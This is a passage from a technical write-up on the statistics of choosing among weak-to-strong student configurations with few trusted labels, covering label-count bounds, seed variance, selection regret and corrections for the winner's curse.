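The team first calculated that measuring one model's error to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, could take nearly 20,000 labels. That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds whatever the model's accuracy. It overstates the number needed for the best models in the study, which were wrong on less than 6% of the images. The standard error formula gives about 2,000 labels for those models.

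They then scored finished models on ten separate random validation sets of each size. With 1,000 images per set, they could tell some of the methods apart, but with 100 they could not. Oliver and colleagues repeated the analysis with paired differences, in case comparing models on the same images would solve this, but the chance variation was still larger than the differences between the methods. This fits the formula. The error rates of the semi-supervised methods ranged from 5.35% to 7.62%, so even the best and worst were only 2.3 points apart. Ordering those two correctly 95% of the time would take about 500 labels at a discordance rate of 10%.

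*DMT* (2020) later used 200 validation images on CIFAR-10 instead of the usual 5,000. It scored each correct answer by the probability the model had given it, instead of as 1, so confident correct answers scored higher than less confident ones. The researchers found that this helped them compare similar settings that ordinary accuracy could not separate.

For weak-to-strong students, this way of scoring is risky. The confidence term, for example, could raise the score without making any more answers correct.

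### Choosing a trained student or a recipe to run again

The label counts above are for comparing two students that have already been trained. If the chooser will use one of them as it is, luck in training doesn't matter, because a lucky student keeps the real accuracy it gained. But the chooser may plan to run the winning configuration again, perhaps on a larger set of weak labels. The new run will use a different random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples, so it may turn out better or worse than the first.

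The effect of the seed can be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread wider than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. They put the sampling error of their 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points. They calculated that detecting a 6.3-point difference between recipes with 90% power would take about 11 runs of each, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. However, three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and one of them seems to have partly failed. It left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

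Other fine-tuning runs have varied much less. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports three runs of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. At the five checkpoints tested, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 1.0 points on one set of mathematics problems and 1.2 to 2.0 on another.

If the accuracy of individual runs has a standard deviation of s, and the chooser trains each of two recipes k times, then:

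variance of the measured difference = 2s²/k + variance from the limited number of labels

More labels reduce only the second term. Suppose one recipe is 2 points better on average and s is 1 point. With one run of each and unlimited labels, the better recipe scores higher only 92% of the time. If s were 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment, this would fall to 63%. With 600 labels, 10% discordance and s at 1 point, the better recipe scores higher about 85% of the time, and averaging three runs of each recipe raises this to at least 90%. The extra runs take computing time, but the chooser can score them all on the same expert labels.

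Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) ran the standard study of these sources of variation, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They trained models on five tasks, changing one source of randomness at a time. The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variance. The network's random starting values generally caused less than half as much.

Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated ways of deciding whether one method beats another. Comparing single runs gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements, partly because a method counted as better only if its lead was as large as a typical published gain. They recommend training the two methods in pairs, varying as much as possible between pairs, and counting how often each method wins. With 50 pairs, this gave false positives about 5% of the time and missed about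 30% of real improvements. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) used this approach in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, with 30 pairs for each of their models.

Training the same configuration with many seeds and keeping the best run is unlikely to produce a better model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10, where runs averaged 94.42% accuracy and the best exceeded 95%. The runs that did well on one set of test images did no better than average on a second set, with a correlation of only 3.1% between the two, so their advantage came from the particular test images.

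This does not hold for every measure. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied how often a network's answer provably stays the same under small changes to the input. The differences between seeds were far larger, and they carried over to new data with correlations of 96.3% in one case and 45.5% in another. Wang also found that pairs of training seeds differed significantly more often than chance would explain on one benchmark, and less often on another.

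A few expert labels are therefore enough to catch a run that went badly wrong, but not to find the best of several good ones. At a discordance rate of 20%, about 90 labels would usually be enough to detect a drop like the 7.7 points in the Greek experiment. Confirming a half-point difference between two normal runs at the same rate would take more than 20,000 labels, if the difference is real.

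## How many labels it takes to choose among many configurations

The 180 possible configurations counted earlier form 16,110 pairs. Ordering every pair correctly would take an enormous number of labels, but the chooser only needs to find one good configuration.

The number of labels needed depends on the goal. Finding a configuration close to the best, for example within 1 point of accuracy, takes the fewest. Finding the single best one takes more, because the runner-up may be almost as good. Ranking all the configurations takes more still, because many in the middle will be nearly tied.

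Suppose the true accuracies of 20 configurations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best leads the runner-up by about 0.9 points, while neighbors in the middle of the ranking are about 0.25 points apart. Under the paired formula with a discordance rate of 10%, ordering two configurations correctly 95% of the time takes about 3,300 labels if they are 0.9 points apart and about 43,000 if they are 0.25 points apart.

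Statisticians call this kind of problem ranking and selection. *Ranking and Selection* (2014) describes judging a method either by its probability of picking the true best option or by its opportunity cost. The opportunity cost, or selection regret, is the true accuracy of the best available configuration minus that of the chosen one. If the top two are 0.1 points apart, choosing between them by coin flip picks the wrong one half the time but loses only 0.05 points on average. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) uses a compromise, in which a method must usually find the best option, but only when that option leads by at least a set margin.

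Rank correlation is also a poor guide to how well someone will choose, because it compares two complete orderings, while the choice depends mainly on the top. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) makes this point about settings for DPO, a way of training language models on pairs of better and worse replies. The study therefore also measured the regret from picking whichever configuration was ahead at each checkpoint. Picking long before the end of training could give little or no regret, though the best time to pick varied with model size.

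Whoever chooses the configuration still has to decide how close to the best is close enough. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) set its tolerance at 0.1% of a reference model's performance, because changing the random seed alone had about that much effect. That reasoning suits a configuration that will be trained again, since random variation in the next run could easily cancel a smaller advantage. If the trained student will be used as it is, the tolerance depends on how much a point of accuracy matters.

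### A guarantee that covers every configuration

The standard guarantee starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which Oliver and colleagues applied to a single model. If a configuration is scored on n random labels, the chance that its score is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²), whatever its true accuracy.

Suppose all K scores are within ε/2 of the true accuracies. The best configuration then scores at most ε/2 below its true accuracy, and the winner, which has the highest score, scores at least as high. The winner's score is at most ε/2 above its true accuracy, so its true accuracy is within ε of the best.

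The remaining step is to make it unlikely that any score is off by more than ε/2. The union bound says that the chance of at least one of several failures is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. With K configurations, that sum is 2Ke^(−nε²/2). Keeping it below δ, the acceptable risk of failure, requires:

n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2K/δ)

With 20 configurations, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% risk of failure, this is 800 × ln(800), or about 5,300 labels, which is more than most people choosing a student could collect.

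### Why 300 labels may be enough

The best configuration only has to outscore every configuration that is at least 5 points worse, so the 20 scores don't all have to be accurate. There are at most 19 such comparisons, and dividing an acceptable risk of 5% among them allows each a 0.26% chance of going wrong. That raises z in the paired formula from 1.645 to 2.79, which requires about 300 labels at a discordance rate of 10%. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) describes this way of dividing the risk, called a Bonferroni correction, and warns that it tends to require more data than necessary.

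Both calculations multiply a variance by a factor for the required certainty, then divide by ε². Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible case, including two students that are each right half the time but never on the same question. In that case, the difference between their scores has a variance of 1 per label. At 10% discordance and a 5-point gap, the variance is only 0.0975, about a tenth as large. The certainty factor is 13.4 for the guarantee and 7.8 for the paired calculation, which assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve. Together, these two differences mean the guarantee needs about 18 times as many labels.

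The larger set also measures all 20 accuracies to within 2.5 points. The 300-label figure depends on the discordance rate and would be about 600 at a rate of 20%.

The table shows how the number of labels grows with the number of configurations, for a 5% risk of failure and 10% discordance in the paired columns.

| Configurations | Hoeffding, within 5 points | Paired, within 5 points | Paired, within 2.5 points |
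|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,500 | 110 | 430 |
| 20 | 5,300 | 300 | 1,240 |
| 180 | 7,100 | 460 | 1,890 |
| 1,000 | 8,500 | 590 | 2,400 |

Going from 20 configurations to 180 requires only about 50% more labels in the paired calculation. Each comparison must be less likely to fail, but the tails of a bell curve shrink so quickly that a slightly higher z is enough. Halving the tolerance requires four times as many labels. So trying more configurations usually adds fewer labels than reducing the tolerance. This assumes that the chooser fixes the list of configurations before seeing any scores.

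The same slow growth appears in work on models that predict properties of quantum systems, where *Provably scalable learning from quantum many-body data via locality* (2025) derives a validation set size that grows with the logarithm of the number of configurations.

The comparisons also don't all need the same margin for error. *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) compares every candidate with one reference model and uses narrower margins for candidates whose predictions are closer to the reference's. The candidate with the lowest measured error can therefore lose to one with a slightly higher error but a narrower margin. Someone choosing a student could use the default configuration as the reference and, on yes-or-no questions, use unlabeled examples to measure how often each alternative disagrees with it.

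### One label scores every configuration

Choosing among many options from noisy results may sound like a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. Each pull costs money and gives information about only that machine, so a good strategy is to stop playing the poor ones quickly.

By contrast, once an expert has answered a question, the answer can score all 20 students, or all 180. Kuboyama (2026) defines the problem this way in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, with each expert label revealed to every candidate at once. Dropping a poor configuration early therefore saves computing time but no expert time.

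Drawing separate random examples for each of the 20 configurations would waste many labels. Telling a student with 75% accuracy from one with 70% at the same level of certainty would take about 1,240 labels per configuration, or nearly 25,000 in total. A bandit strategy would reduce this total by dropping poor configurations, but using the same examples for every configuration takes only 300 labels.

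Kuboyama's results also show that finding the exact best classifier takes more labels than finding one close to the best. The study compared image classifiers by a measure that penalizes confident errors more than less confident ones. Determining with certainty which classifier would do best if all 10,000 images were labeled took 68% to 91% of the labels, depending on the case. Accepting a classifier within a small tolerance of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%. Both ranges are high because the method requires certainty and because this measure, unlike plain accuracy, can depend on examples where the classifiers agree.

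### What a small set loses on average

The guarantees above limit how often a bad choice happens. Someone with 100 labels may care more about how much accuracy they lose on average.

For the 20 configurations whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, suppose that any two have a discordance rate of about 10%. The difference between their scores then has a chance variance of about 0.1/n. This is the same as giving each score an independent error with a variance of 0.05/n, since any error that all the scores share cancels out in the difference.

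With 100 labels, the error has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, slightly more than the real spread of 2 points. The real variance is 4 squared points and the error variance is 5, so the scores have a standard deviation of √9 = 3 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 5.6 points above average. Four ninths of that lead, or 2.5 points, is real, and the rest is due to error. The true best is 1.87 × 2 = 3.7 points above average, so the selection regret is about 1.2 points.

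In general, if s is the standard deviation of the error, τ the real spread and m the expected highest of K standard bell-curve draws:

average selection regret = mτ(1 − τ/√(τ² + s²)), where s² = d/(2n)

The last column of the table is a numerical approximation.

| Labels | Average regret | Chance of picking the true best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 3.7 points | 5% |
| 25 | 2.2 points | 17% |
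| 100 | 1.2 points | about 30% |
| 400 | 0.5 points | about 55% |
| 1,600 | 0.1 points | about 75% |

A small set of labels can be enough to choose a good configuration without identifying the best one. With 100 labels, the chooser misses the best configuration about 70% of the time but still gets two thirds of the possible gain over a random choice. With 400 labels, it misses the best configuration almost half the time, but its choice is on average half a point worse than the best.

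The real spread between configurations has little effect on average regret. With 100 labels, average regret is 1.1 points if the spread is 1 point and just under 1 point if it is 4. The chooser makes more mistakes when configurations are close together, but each mistake adds less regret.

Adding configurations can increase regret and still be worthwhile. If the chooser uses 100 labels to pick from 180 configurations instead of 20, all from the same bell curve, regret rises from 1.2 points to 1.8 because the best of 180 is better than the best of 20. But the chosen student is about 1.1 points more accurate on average. This gain requires the added configurations to be as good on average as the first 20, so adding careless ones would not help.

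Real configurations won't follow this model exactly. Some training runs fail badly, and neighboring stopping points from one run will have a lower discordance rate than two students trained with different losses if, as is likely, they are more alike.

Measured regrets are similar in size. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) chose among six models large enough to fit noisy training labels perfectly. With 40 validation examples, the chosen model's error rate was on average 0.94 points above the best model's. With the full validation sets, this gap fell to 0.31 points. The validation labels were also noisy, but their errors were random, unlike a weak supervisor's.

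Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, tested how many labels it takes to find a model within 1% of the best accuracy. It took fewer than 25 labels on more than half of their 26 tasks, and fewer than 100 on more than 80%. Their method picks the most informative examples to label, so random sampling would probably take more. Earlier methods that also picked their examples often needed several hundred to several thousand labels.

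### Choosing a mixture of weak supervisors

So far, the choice has been between trained students. Li and Cai analyze the related choice of how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors that have labeled the same examples. The student trains on the weighted average of their numerical labels. Its error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the true answers.

The student is a linear learner, so training it on a 60/40 mixture of two supervisors' labels gives the same predictions as training one student on each supervisor's labels and mixing the students' predictions 60/40. Choosing the weights therefore means choosing how to mix the predictions of a fixed set of students, which makes exact answers possible.

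Li and Cai first show why unlabeled data cannot settle the choice. In their example, each case has three independent features, u, z and v, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Supervisor 1 gives the label 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. The true answer is u/2 + v in one possible world and exactly the opposite in the other. These are the resulting squared errors:

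| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The features, the weak labels and the students' predictions are identical in both worlds, so unlabeled data cannot distinguish them, however much there is. But the better student in one world is the worse one in the other. In either world, the loss with equal weights is 0.25 higher than with the best weights, and Li and Cai prove that no rule without trusted labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss. In this example, a single correct label would reveal which world is real.

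The table also shows that comparing students by how much they improve on their supervisors can mislead. In world 2, the first student's error is 3 lower than its supervisor's and the second student's is 1 higher, yet the second student is much more accurate. PGR can mislead in the same way when configurations use different supervisors, so comparing the students' own accuracy is safer.

Choosing the most accurate supervisor is not reliable either, because the student may filter out some errors and learn others. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions, but only 0.34 when the student filtered out much more of some supervisors' errors than others'.

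### How the candidates' similarity affects the number of labels

With trusted labels, the chooser can estimate which weights are best. The number of labels needed depends on how many independent ways the candidate students differ, and only indirectly on the number of supervisors. If ten supervisors produce only two distinct students, the chooser has only one difference to resolve. With m supervisors, there are at most m − 1 independent differences, and knowing exactly how the supervisors learned can reduce the effective number further.

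Li and Cai prove that expected regret is at most proportional to the effective number of differences divided by the number of labels, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In their simulations, regret times the number of labels, divided by the noise variance σ², was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 when the effective number of differences was 2, 4 and 8.

Here, doubling the number of labels halves the regret, whereas halving the tolerance in the Hoeffding guarantee takes four times as many labels. The regret falls faster because squared error barely changes when the weights are slightly different from the best ones.

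The regret also depends on where the best mixture lies. It is of order σ² log m/n if the best mixture puts all the weight on one supervisor, and σ²(m − 1)/n if it gives substantial weight to all of them. With 20 supervisors, log m is about 3 and m − 1 is 19. The regret is smaller in the first case because weights cannot be negative, so when the best weight on a supervisor is zero, chance errors that would push it lower have no effect. When every supervisor has a positive weight, chance errors can move the weights in any direction. As the number of supervisors rose from 2 to 512 in simulations, the regret, scaled as before, rose from 0.50 to 7.11 with all the weight on one supervisor and from 1 to 511 with substantial weight on all of them.

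Picking one student is more like the first case, while blending many is the second. Blending can be worth the extra labels. In the two-world example, the best blend has an error of 2, compared with 4.25 for the better single student.

In another simulation, Li and Cai tested whether each student beat the weak labels it learned from. They counted the trusted labels needed to answer this question correctly for every supervisor at once, 90% of the time. When the question was statistically the same for every supervisor, the number stayed at about 100 to 110 as the number of supervisors grew from 2 to 256. When the questions were independent, it rose from 175 to 749. A calculation based on how the questions overlapped came within 6% of every result, while the union bound gave numbers 1.5 to 4 times too high.

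The same reasoning suggests that if many of the 180 configurations produce nearly identical students, choosing among them may take only as many labels as choosing among a much smaller number. The union bound adds a separate chance of error for every configuration, even when the students are nearly identical.

### Rare cases and the limits of the theory

Random labels can miss a rare kind of example altogether. If that kind makes up a share p of all examples, n random labels include none of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a kind that makes up 0.5% of examples, this happens 61% of the time with 100 labels and 22% with 300.

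Li and Cai analyze a model where the best prediction for each kind of case has to be learned separately. Suppose labels are exact, and let p be the probability of a given kind, B the largest possible size of its true answer, and n the number of labels. The smallest regret that any method can guarantee is then the sum of pB²(1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds. A rare kind with very large values can therefore dominate the total, even if the candidates look equally similar on average. With ordinary accuracy, missing a kind that makes up 0.5% of cases can lower the score by at most half a percentage point. Missing it matters more when mistakes on those cases are unusually harmful, as with a rare but urgent medical referral.

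Trusted labels may also be more useful for training than for choosing weights. In one simulation, training directly on the trusted labels began to outperform using them to weight the supervisors after a few dozen labels, or a few hundred when the weighting method had exact information about how the supervisors learned. The simulation's conditions favored direct training, including a target that depended mostly on a few features and the ideal amount of regularization (a penalty that discourages overfitting).

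All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, and their theory covers only squared error and a linear student with fixed settings. Choosing a different learning rate or stopping point for each mixture breaks the linearity that the exact results require, as does ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. Their formulas therefore cannot be used to calculate how many labels are needed to choose among the 180 configurations.

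## Why the chosen configuration's score is too high, and how to correct it

A small set of labels can be enough to pick out a good student, but the chosen student's score tends to overstate its accuracy. Every student's score differs from its true accuracy by chance, depending on which examples were drawn. For a student picked in advance, the score is about equally likely to be too high or too low. But the student with the highest of 20 scores probably has a score that is too high, because a chance overestimate helped it win. Its accuracy on new examples therefore tends to be lower than its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

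### How large the overstatement is

Suppose 20 students are equally accurate and any two have a discordance rate of 10%. With 100 labels, each score again has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the winning score overstates the winner's accuracy by an average of 1.87 × 2.2, or about 4 points. This error affects only the reported accuracy, since choosing any other student would have been just as good.

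If the students really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. With s for the standard deviation of the error, τ for the real spread and m for the expected highest of K standard draws, as in the regret formula:

average overstatement = m s²/√(τ² + s²)

If the configurations' true scores have a spread of 2 points, the chosen configuration's score is too high by about 7.6 points with 25 trusted labels, 3.1 with 100, 1.0 with 400 and 0.3 with 1,600.

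These are averages, and a winner's score can still be lower than its true accuracy if the sample happens to be hard for all 20 students. Luck that the students share doesn't affect the choice and averages out to zero, but its standard deviation is 3.7 points with 100 labels and students that are 75% accurate.

### Why a good choice can come with a bad estimate

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two ways in which a winning score can be too high. It can exceed the winner's own true accuracy, or it can exceed the true accuracy of the best candidate, which may be a different one. The two are linked by an identity:

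excess over the winner's accuracy − excess over the best candidate's accuracy = selection regret

In the example with 100 labels and a real spread of 2 points, the winning score is on average 3.1 points above the winner's accuracy and 1.9 points above the best student's. The difference of 1.2 points is the regret, which is the accuracy lost by not choosing the best student. The other 1.9 points of the overstatement are only an error in the estimate.

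Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, when an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option's true value is, on average, lower than its estimate. They simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values, and published corrected results in Smith and Winkler (2007). When the options were equally good, the average shortfall was 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. When the true values were one standard deviation apart, the analyst chose the best option 73% of the time, and the average shortfall was still 0.54. When they were two standard deviations apart, the analyst chose the best option 92% of the time, and the average shortfall was 0.21.

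Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, observed this effect in machine learning. They tuned two settings of a classifier on 100 random validation sets of 64 examples each. The chosen settings usually worked well, but the chosen model's validation error was far too low to serve as an estimate of its error on new data. They point out that a score with a constant bias is fine for choosing settings, as long as it varies little from sample to sample.

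A comparison is fair only if luck had the same chance to inflate every candidate's score. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models, covering eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, and kept the best of 30 random configurations each time. Picking that configuration on the test labels instead of separate validation labels raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points on average, depending on the benchmark and architecture. When they used test labels for every architecture, an architecture overtook a competitor in only 2 of the 40 architecture-benchmark pairs, and the top architecture on each benchmark stayed the same. When they used test labels for one architecture at a time and validation labels for its competitors, that architecture overtook a competitor in 18 of the 40 pairs.

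### How a student can falsely appear to beat its supervisor

Comparing a chosen student with its weak supervisor is unfair in this way because the student is the highest-scoring of many, while there is only one supervisor. Suppose the supervisor and all 20 students are 75% accurate, and any two of the 21 models have a discordance rate of 10%. On 100 labels, the winning student scores about 79% on average and the supervisor 75%. If a ceiling model is 85% accurate, the apparent PGR is about 0.4, although the true value is 0.

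If 20 students are all exactly as accurate as the supervisor, the supervisor scores highest only about one time in 21. A significance test does not prevent the false claim that the best-scoring student is better. At the usual threshold, McNemar's test should give a false positive in a given student's favor 2.5% of the time, but for the best of 20 students this happens about 21% of the time. Collecting more labels shrinks the apparent gain but does not change this rate. With 100 labels, the best-scoring student would lead the supervisor by about 2 points on average even if every student were actually 2 points worse.

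A large gain is unlikely to come entirely from the winner's curse. If the best student scores 12 points above its supervisor, the curse might account for 4 of those points. But many differences between methods are only a few points, and those could be entirely due to luck.

### The best checkpoint of one training run

Neighboring checkpoints give mostly the same answers, so choosing among them inflates the winning score less than choosing among the same number of separate students. Suppose accuracy has stopped improving, and from each checkpoint to the next the student goes from right to wrong on 1% of examples and from wrong to right on another 1%. If different examples change each time, the discordance rate is 2% between neighbors and 18% between the first and last of ten checkpoints. The highest of the ten scores on 100 labels is then about 2.7 points too high on average, compared with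 3.4 points for ten separate students with 10% discordance between each pair.

Saving checkpoints ten times as often over the same stretch of training adds 81 candidates but raises the overstatement only from 2.7 to 3.1 points.

However, when a checkpoint scores high by luck, the checkpoints just before and after it usually do too, so chance alone can produce a smooth rise and fall that looks like a real peak. High neighboring scores are therefore weak evidence that the best checkpoint is really better.

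### One example, several corrections

Suppose 20 students average 75% on 100 labels, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the winner scores 81%. The discordance rate is again 10%. For simplicity, the table uses a standard error of 4.3 points throughout, which is the value for a student with 75% accuracy.

| Method | Estimate of the winner's accuracy | 95% interval | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
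| No correction | 81% | 72% to 90% | 0 |
| Checking set | score on the new labels | ±8.5 points | 100 |
| Larger checking set | score on the new labels | ±4.2 points | 400 |
| Nested cross-validation | average over the folds | roughly ±8.5 points at best | 0 |
| Shrinkage | 77.7% | 70% to 86% | 0 |
| Simultaneous intervals | none | 68% to 94% | 0 |
| Conditional, runner-up at 80% | 79.2% | 62% to 89% | 0 |
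| Conditional, runner-up at 77% | 81% | 72% to 90% | 0 |

None of these corrections is meant to improve the choice. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, choosing the option with the highest uncorrected score gave the lowest regret whenever the options really differed.

### A fresh checking set

The simplest correction is to score the chosen configuration on a checking set. The new score is unbiased no matter how many configurations were compared or how their accuracies are spread, as long as the checking examples are a random sample of the cases that matter and the choice is final before anyone looks at the result.

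The supervisor should answer the checking questions too, which takes no additional expert time. If exactly one of the student and supervisor is right on 20% of the questions, 400 labels are enough to measure the student's lead to within about 4.4 points.

Labels set aside to score the chosen configuration cannot also help choose it. In the 20-student model, selecting with 100 of 200 labels instead of all 200 raises the average regret by about 0.4 points. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) found a larger loss in simulations based on a trial of job training at 13 sites. Choosing a site with half the data and estimating its effect with the other half lowered the true benefit at the chosen site by more than a quarter.

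### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses every label for both choosing and scoring, but never in the same round. The chooser divides the 100 labels into ten folds. In each round, the chooser picks the top student on 90 labels and scores it on the remaining fold of 10. After ten rounds, each fold has been used once for scoring, and the chooser averages the ten scores. The final choice still uses all 100 labels.

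Cross-validation usually requires retraining models many times. Here the students learned from weak labels rather than the trusted ones, so only their scores need to be recomputed. But if the trusted labels also helped train a label filter, both the filter and the students would need retraining for every fold.

The bias returns if the settings are not chosen again within each outer fold. Cawley and Talbot compared nested cross-validation with a common shortcut, which tunes the settings once on all the data and then cross-validates with those settings fixed. The shortcut gave a lower estimated error on all 13 of their datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, even though they tuned only two settings.

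The average over the folds estimates how well a student chosen with 90 labels performs. In the 20-student model, choosing with 90 labels gives a result less than 0.1 points worse than choosing with 100. But the chosen student may differ between folds, so the average does not describe any particular student. Its uncertainty is also hard to quantify because, as Cawley and Talbot note, there is no unbiased estimator of the variance of cross-validation scores.

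### Shrinkage toward the average

Shrinkage moves each score part of the way back to the average. As in the regret model, chance errors account for 5 of the 9 squared points of variance in these scores, so about four ninths of any lead over the average is real. The winner's lead of 6 points shrinks to 2.7, giving a corrected score of 77.7%. The interval stays wide because the whole sample may have been easy or hard for every student.

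Shrinkage keeps the scores in the same order when all are equally noisy, but it can change the choice when some are noisier than others. Suppose one configuration scores 6 points above the average on 25 labels, and the chooser then stops scoring it, while another scores 5 points above the average on 400 labels. If the true scores have a spread of 2 points, these leads shrink to 1.0 and 3.8, so the second configuration now ranks first.

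Shrinkage needs no new labels, but it depends on the spread of the students' true scores, which can be estimated only roughly from twenty measured scores. In the example, the data are compatible with a true lead of anywhere from 0.2 to 4.4 points. A few failed runs make the estimate worse. If 17 students are equally good and three are 20 points lower, shrinkage based on the overall variance treats 91% of the winner's lead as real, although none of its lead over the other 16 is. Obvious failures should therefore be removed before the calculation.

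Andrews and colleagues found the same weakness in data on economic mobility in American neighborhoods, where a bell curve fitted the true differences poorly. Shrinkage reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the city.

### Simultaneous intervals

Intervals that hold for all 20 students at once also hold for the chosen student, whichever one it is. With a Bonferroni correction, each interval may fail only 0.25% of the time, so it extends 3.02 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. Narrowing it to the width of an ordinary interval would take about 2.4 times as many labels, or 3.4 times as many with 180 configurations.

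Bonferroni intervals are valid no matter how the students' errors are related. Students scored on the same questions share much of their sampling error, and accounting for this reduces the multiplier from 3.02 to about 2.7 in the example.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) narrows the interval by mostly ignoring candidates that had little chance of winning. If the winner is far ahead of the other candidates, its zoom correction approaches an ordinary interval. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two language models' replies, the correction cut the number of models that might have the best win rate from nine to six.

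The method would not help in the example. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the lower end of the interval improves only when some student trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni margin. The required gap is 52 points with 100 labels and 13 points with 1,600. The method is better suited to large leaderboards than to a few hundred expert labels.

### Inference on winners

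Andrews and colleagues correct the winner's score using the fact that it had to exceed the runner-up's. If the scores were independent, the winner's score would follow a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. Their conditional method estimates the winner's true accuracy as the value that would make the observed score the median of this cut-off curve. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever candidate wins. Students scored on the same questions have correlated errors, which moves the cutoff, so the chooser also needs to estimate the correlations from the students' answers.

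The correction depends heavily on the runner-up's score. In the example, a runner-up at 77% leaves the winner's estimate at 81%, because a 4-point lead is large when the students' scores share most of their chance error. A runner-up at 80% lowers the estimate to 79.2% and the bottom of the interval to 62%. As the gap closes further, the bottom of the interval falls without limit.

To avoid such extreme intervals, Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method that first builds a very cautious simultaneous interval, then applies the conditional method inside it. In the example, this keeps the lower end at about 66%. The hybrid guarantees coverage on average over all possible winners, but not for each particular winner. On the neighborhood data, the average interval was 1.1 percentile points wide without correction, 3.6 with the hybrid and 21.5 with the conditional method.

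Their job-training example also shows that disappointing later results can have other causes. One site, in San Jose, raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but the average effect at 12 later sites that copied its program was −$1,135. In simulations with 13 such sites, the estimate for the winning site was too high almost 90% of the time. But San Jose was so far ahead that the correction changed its estimate by at most $3, so the later sites probably did worse because their programs or circumstances were different. Likewise, if a student does much worse on new cases than a corrected interval allows, the likely reason is that the cases are different.

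These methods assume that errors follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true with 100 yes-or-no results. A newer approach adds randomness to the choice of configuration. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gives shorter intervals than existing methods, with choices almost as good as always taking the top scorer.

For most people choosing a student, a checking set is still the best correction if they have enough trusted labels for one. If they don't, nested cross-validation is a reasonable substitute, since it doesn't assume a bell curve or require an estimate of the real spread.

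### Favoring a simpler or preset configuration

The one-standard-error rule, an old convention for tuning statistical models, is meant to keep noise from driving the choice. It takes the simplest option whose score is within one standard error of the best. With a standard error of 4.3 points and a top score of 81%, about six of the 20 students would qualify. If simplicity is unrelated to accuracy, choosing the simplest of them loses about 1 point on average compared with choosing the top scorer. The standard error of the difference between two students is a better threshold because it excludes the error their scores share. Here it is 3.2 points, so three or four students qualify and the loss falls to about 0.7 points.

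The rule helps if simpler configurations tend to be better than their scores suggest. Cawley and Talbot found some support for this when they compared a classifier that had one scale setting for all input features with a version that had one for each feature. The simple version was significantly better on most of the 13 datasets, even though the flexible version could always be set to match it. On a heart disease dataset, the flexible version scored better on the measure used for tuning but got 22.8% of test cases wrong, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. However, the flexible version had the lower average error on three datasets, and was significantly better on one of them, a set of images.

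It isn't obvious what "simplest" means in weak-to-strong training. Breaking ties in favor of stopping early gives the student less time to learn the supervisor's errors, but it can also lower accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that when student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising throughout training.

Another option is to keep a default configuration unless an alternative beats it by a set margin. The right margin depends on how the chooser expected the two to compare before seeing the scores. Suppose experience on similar tasks suggests that the alternative is 2 points worse than the default, give or take 2 points. At a discordance rate of 10%, the margin should then be 5 points with 100 labels, or 1.25 points with 400. If there was no reason to expect the default to be better, the margin should be zero.

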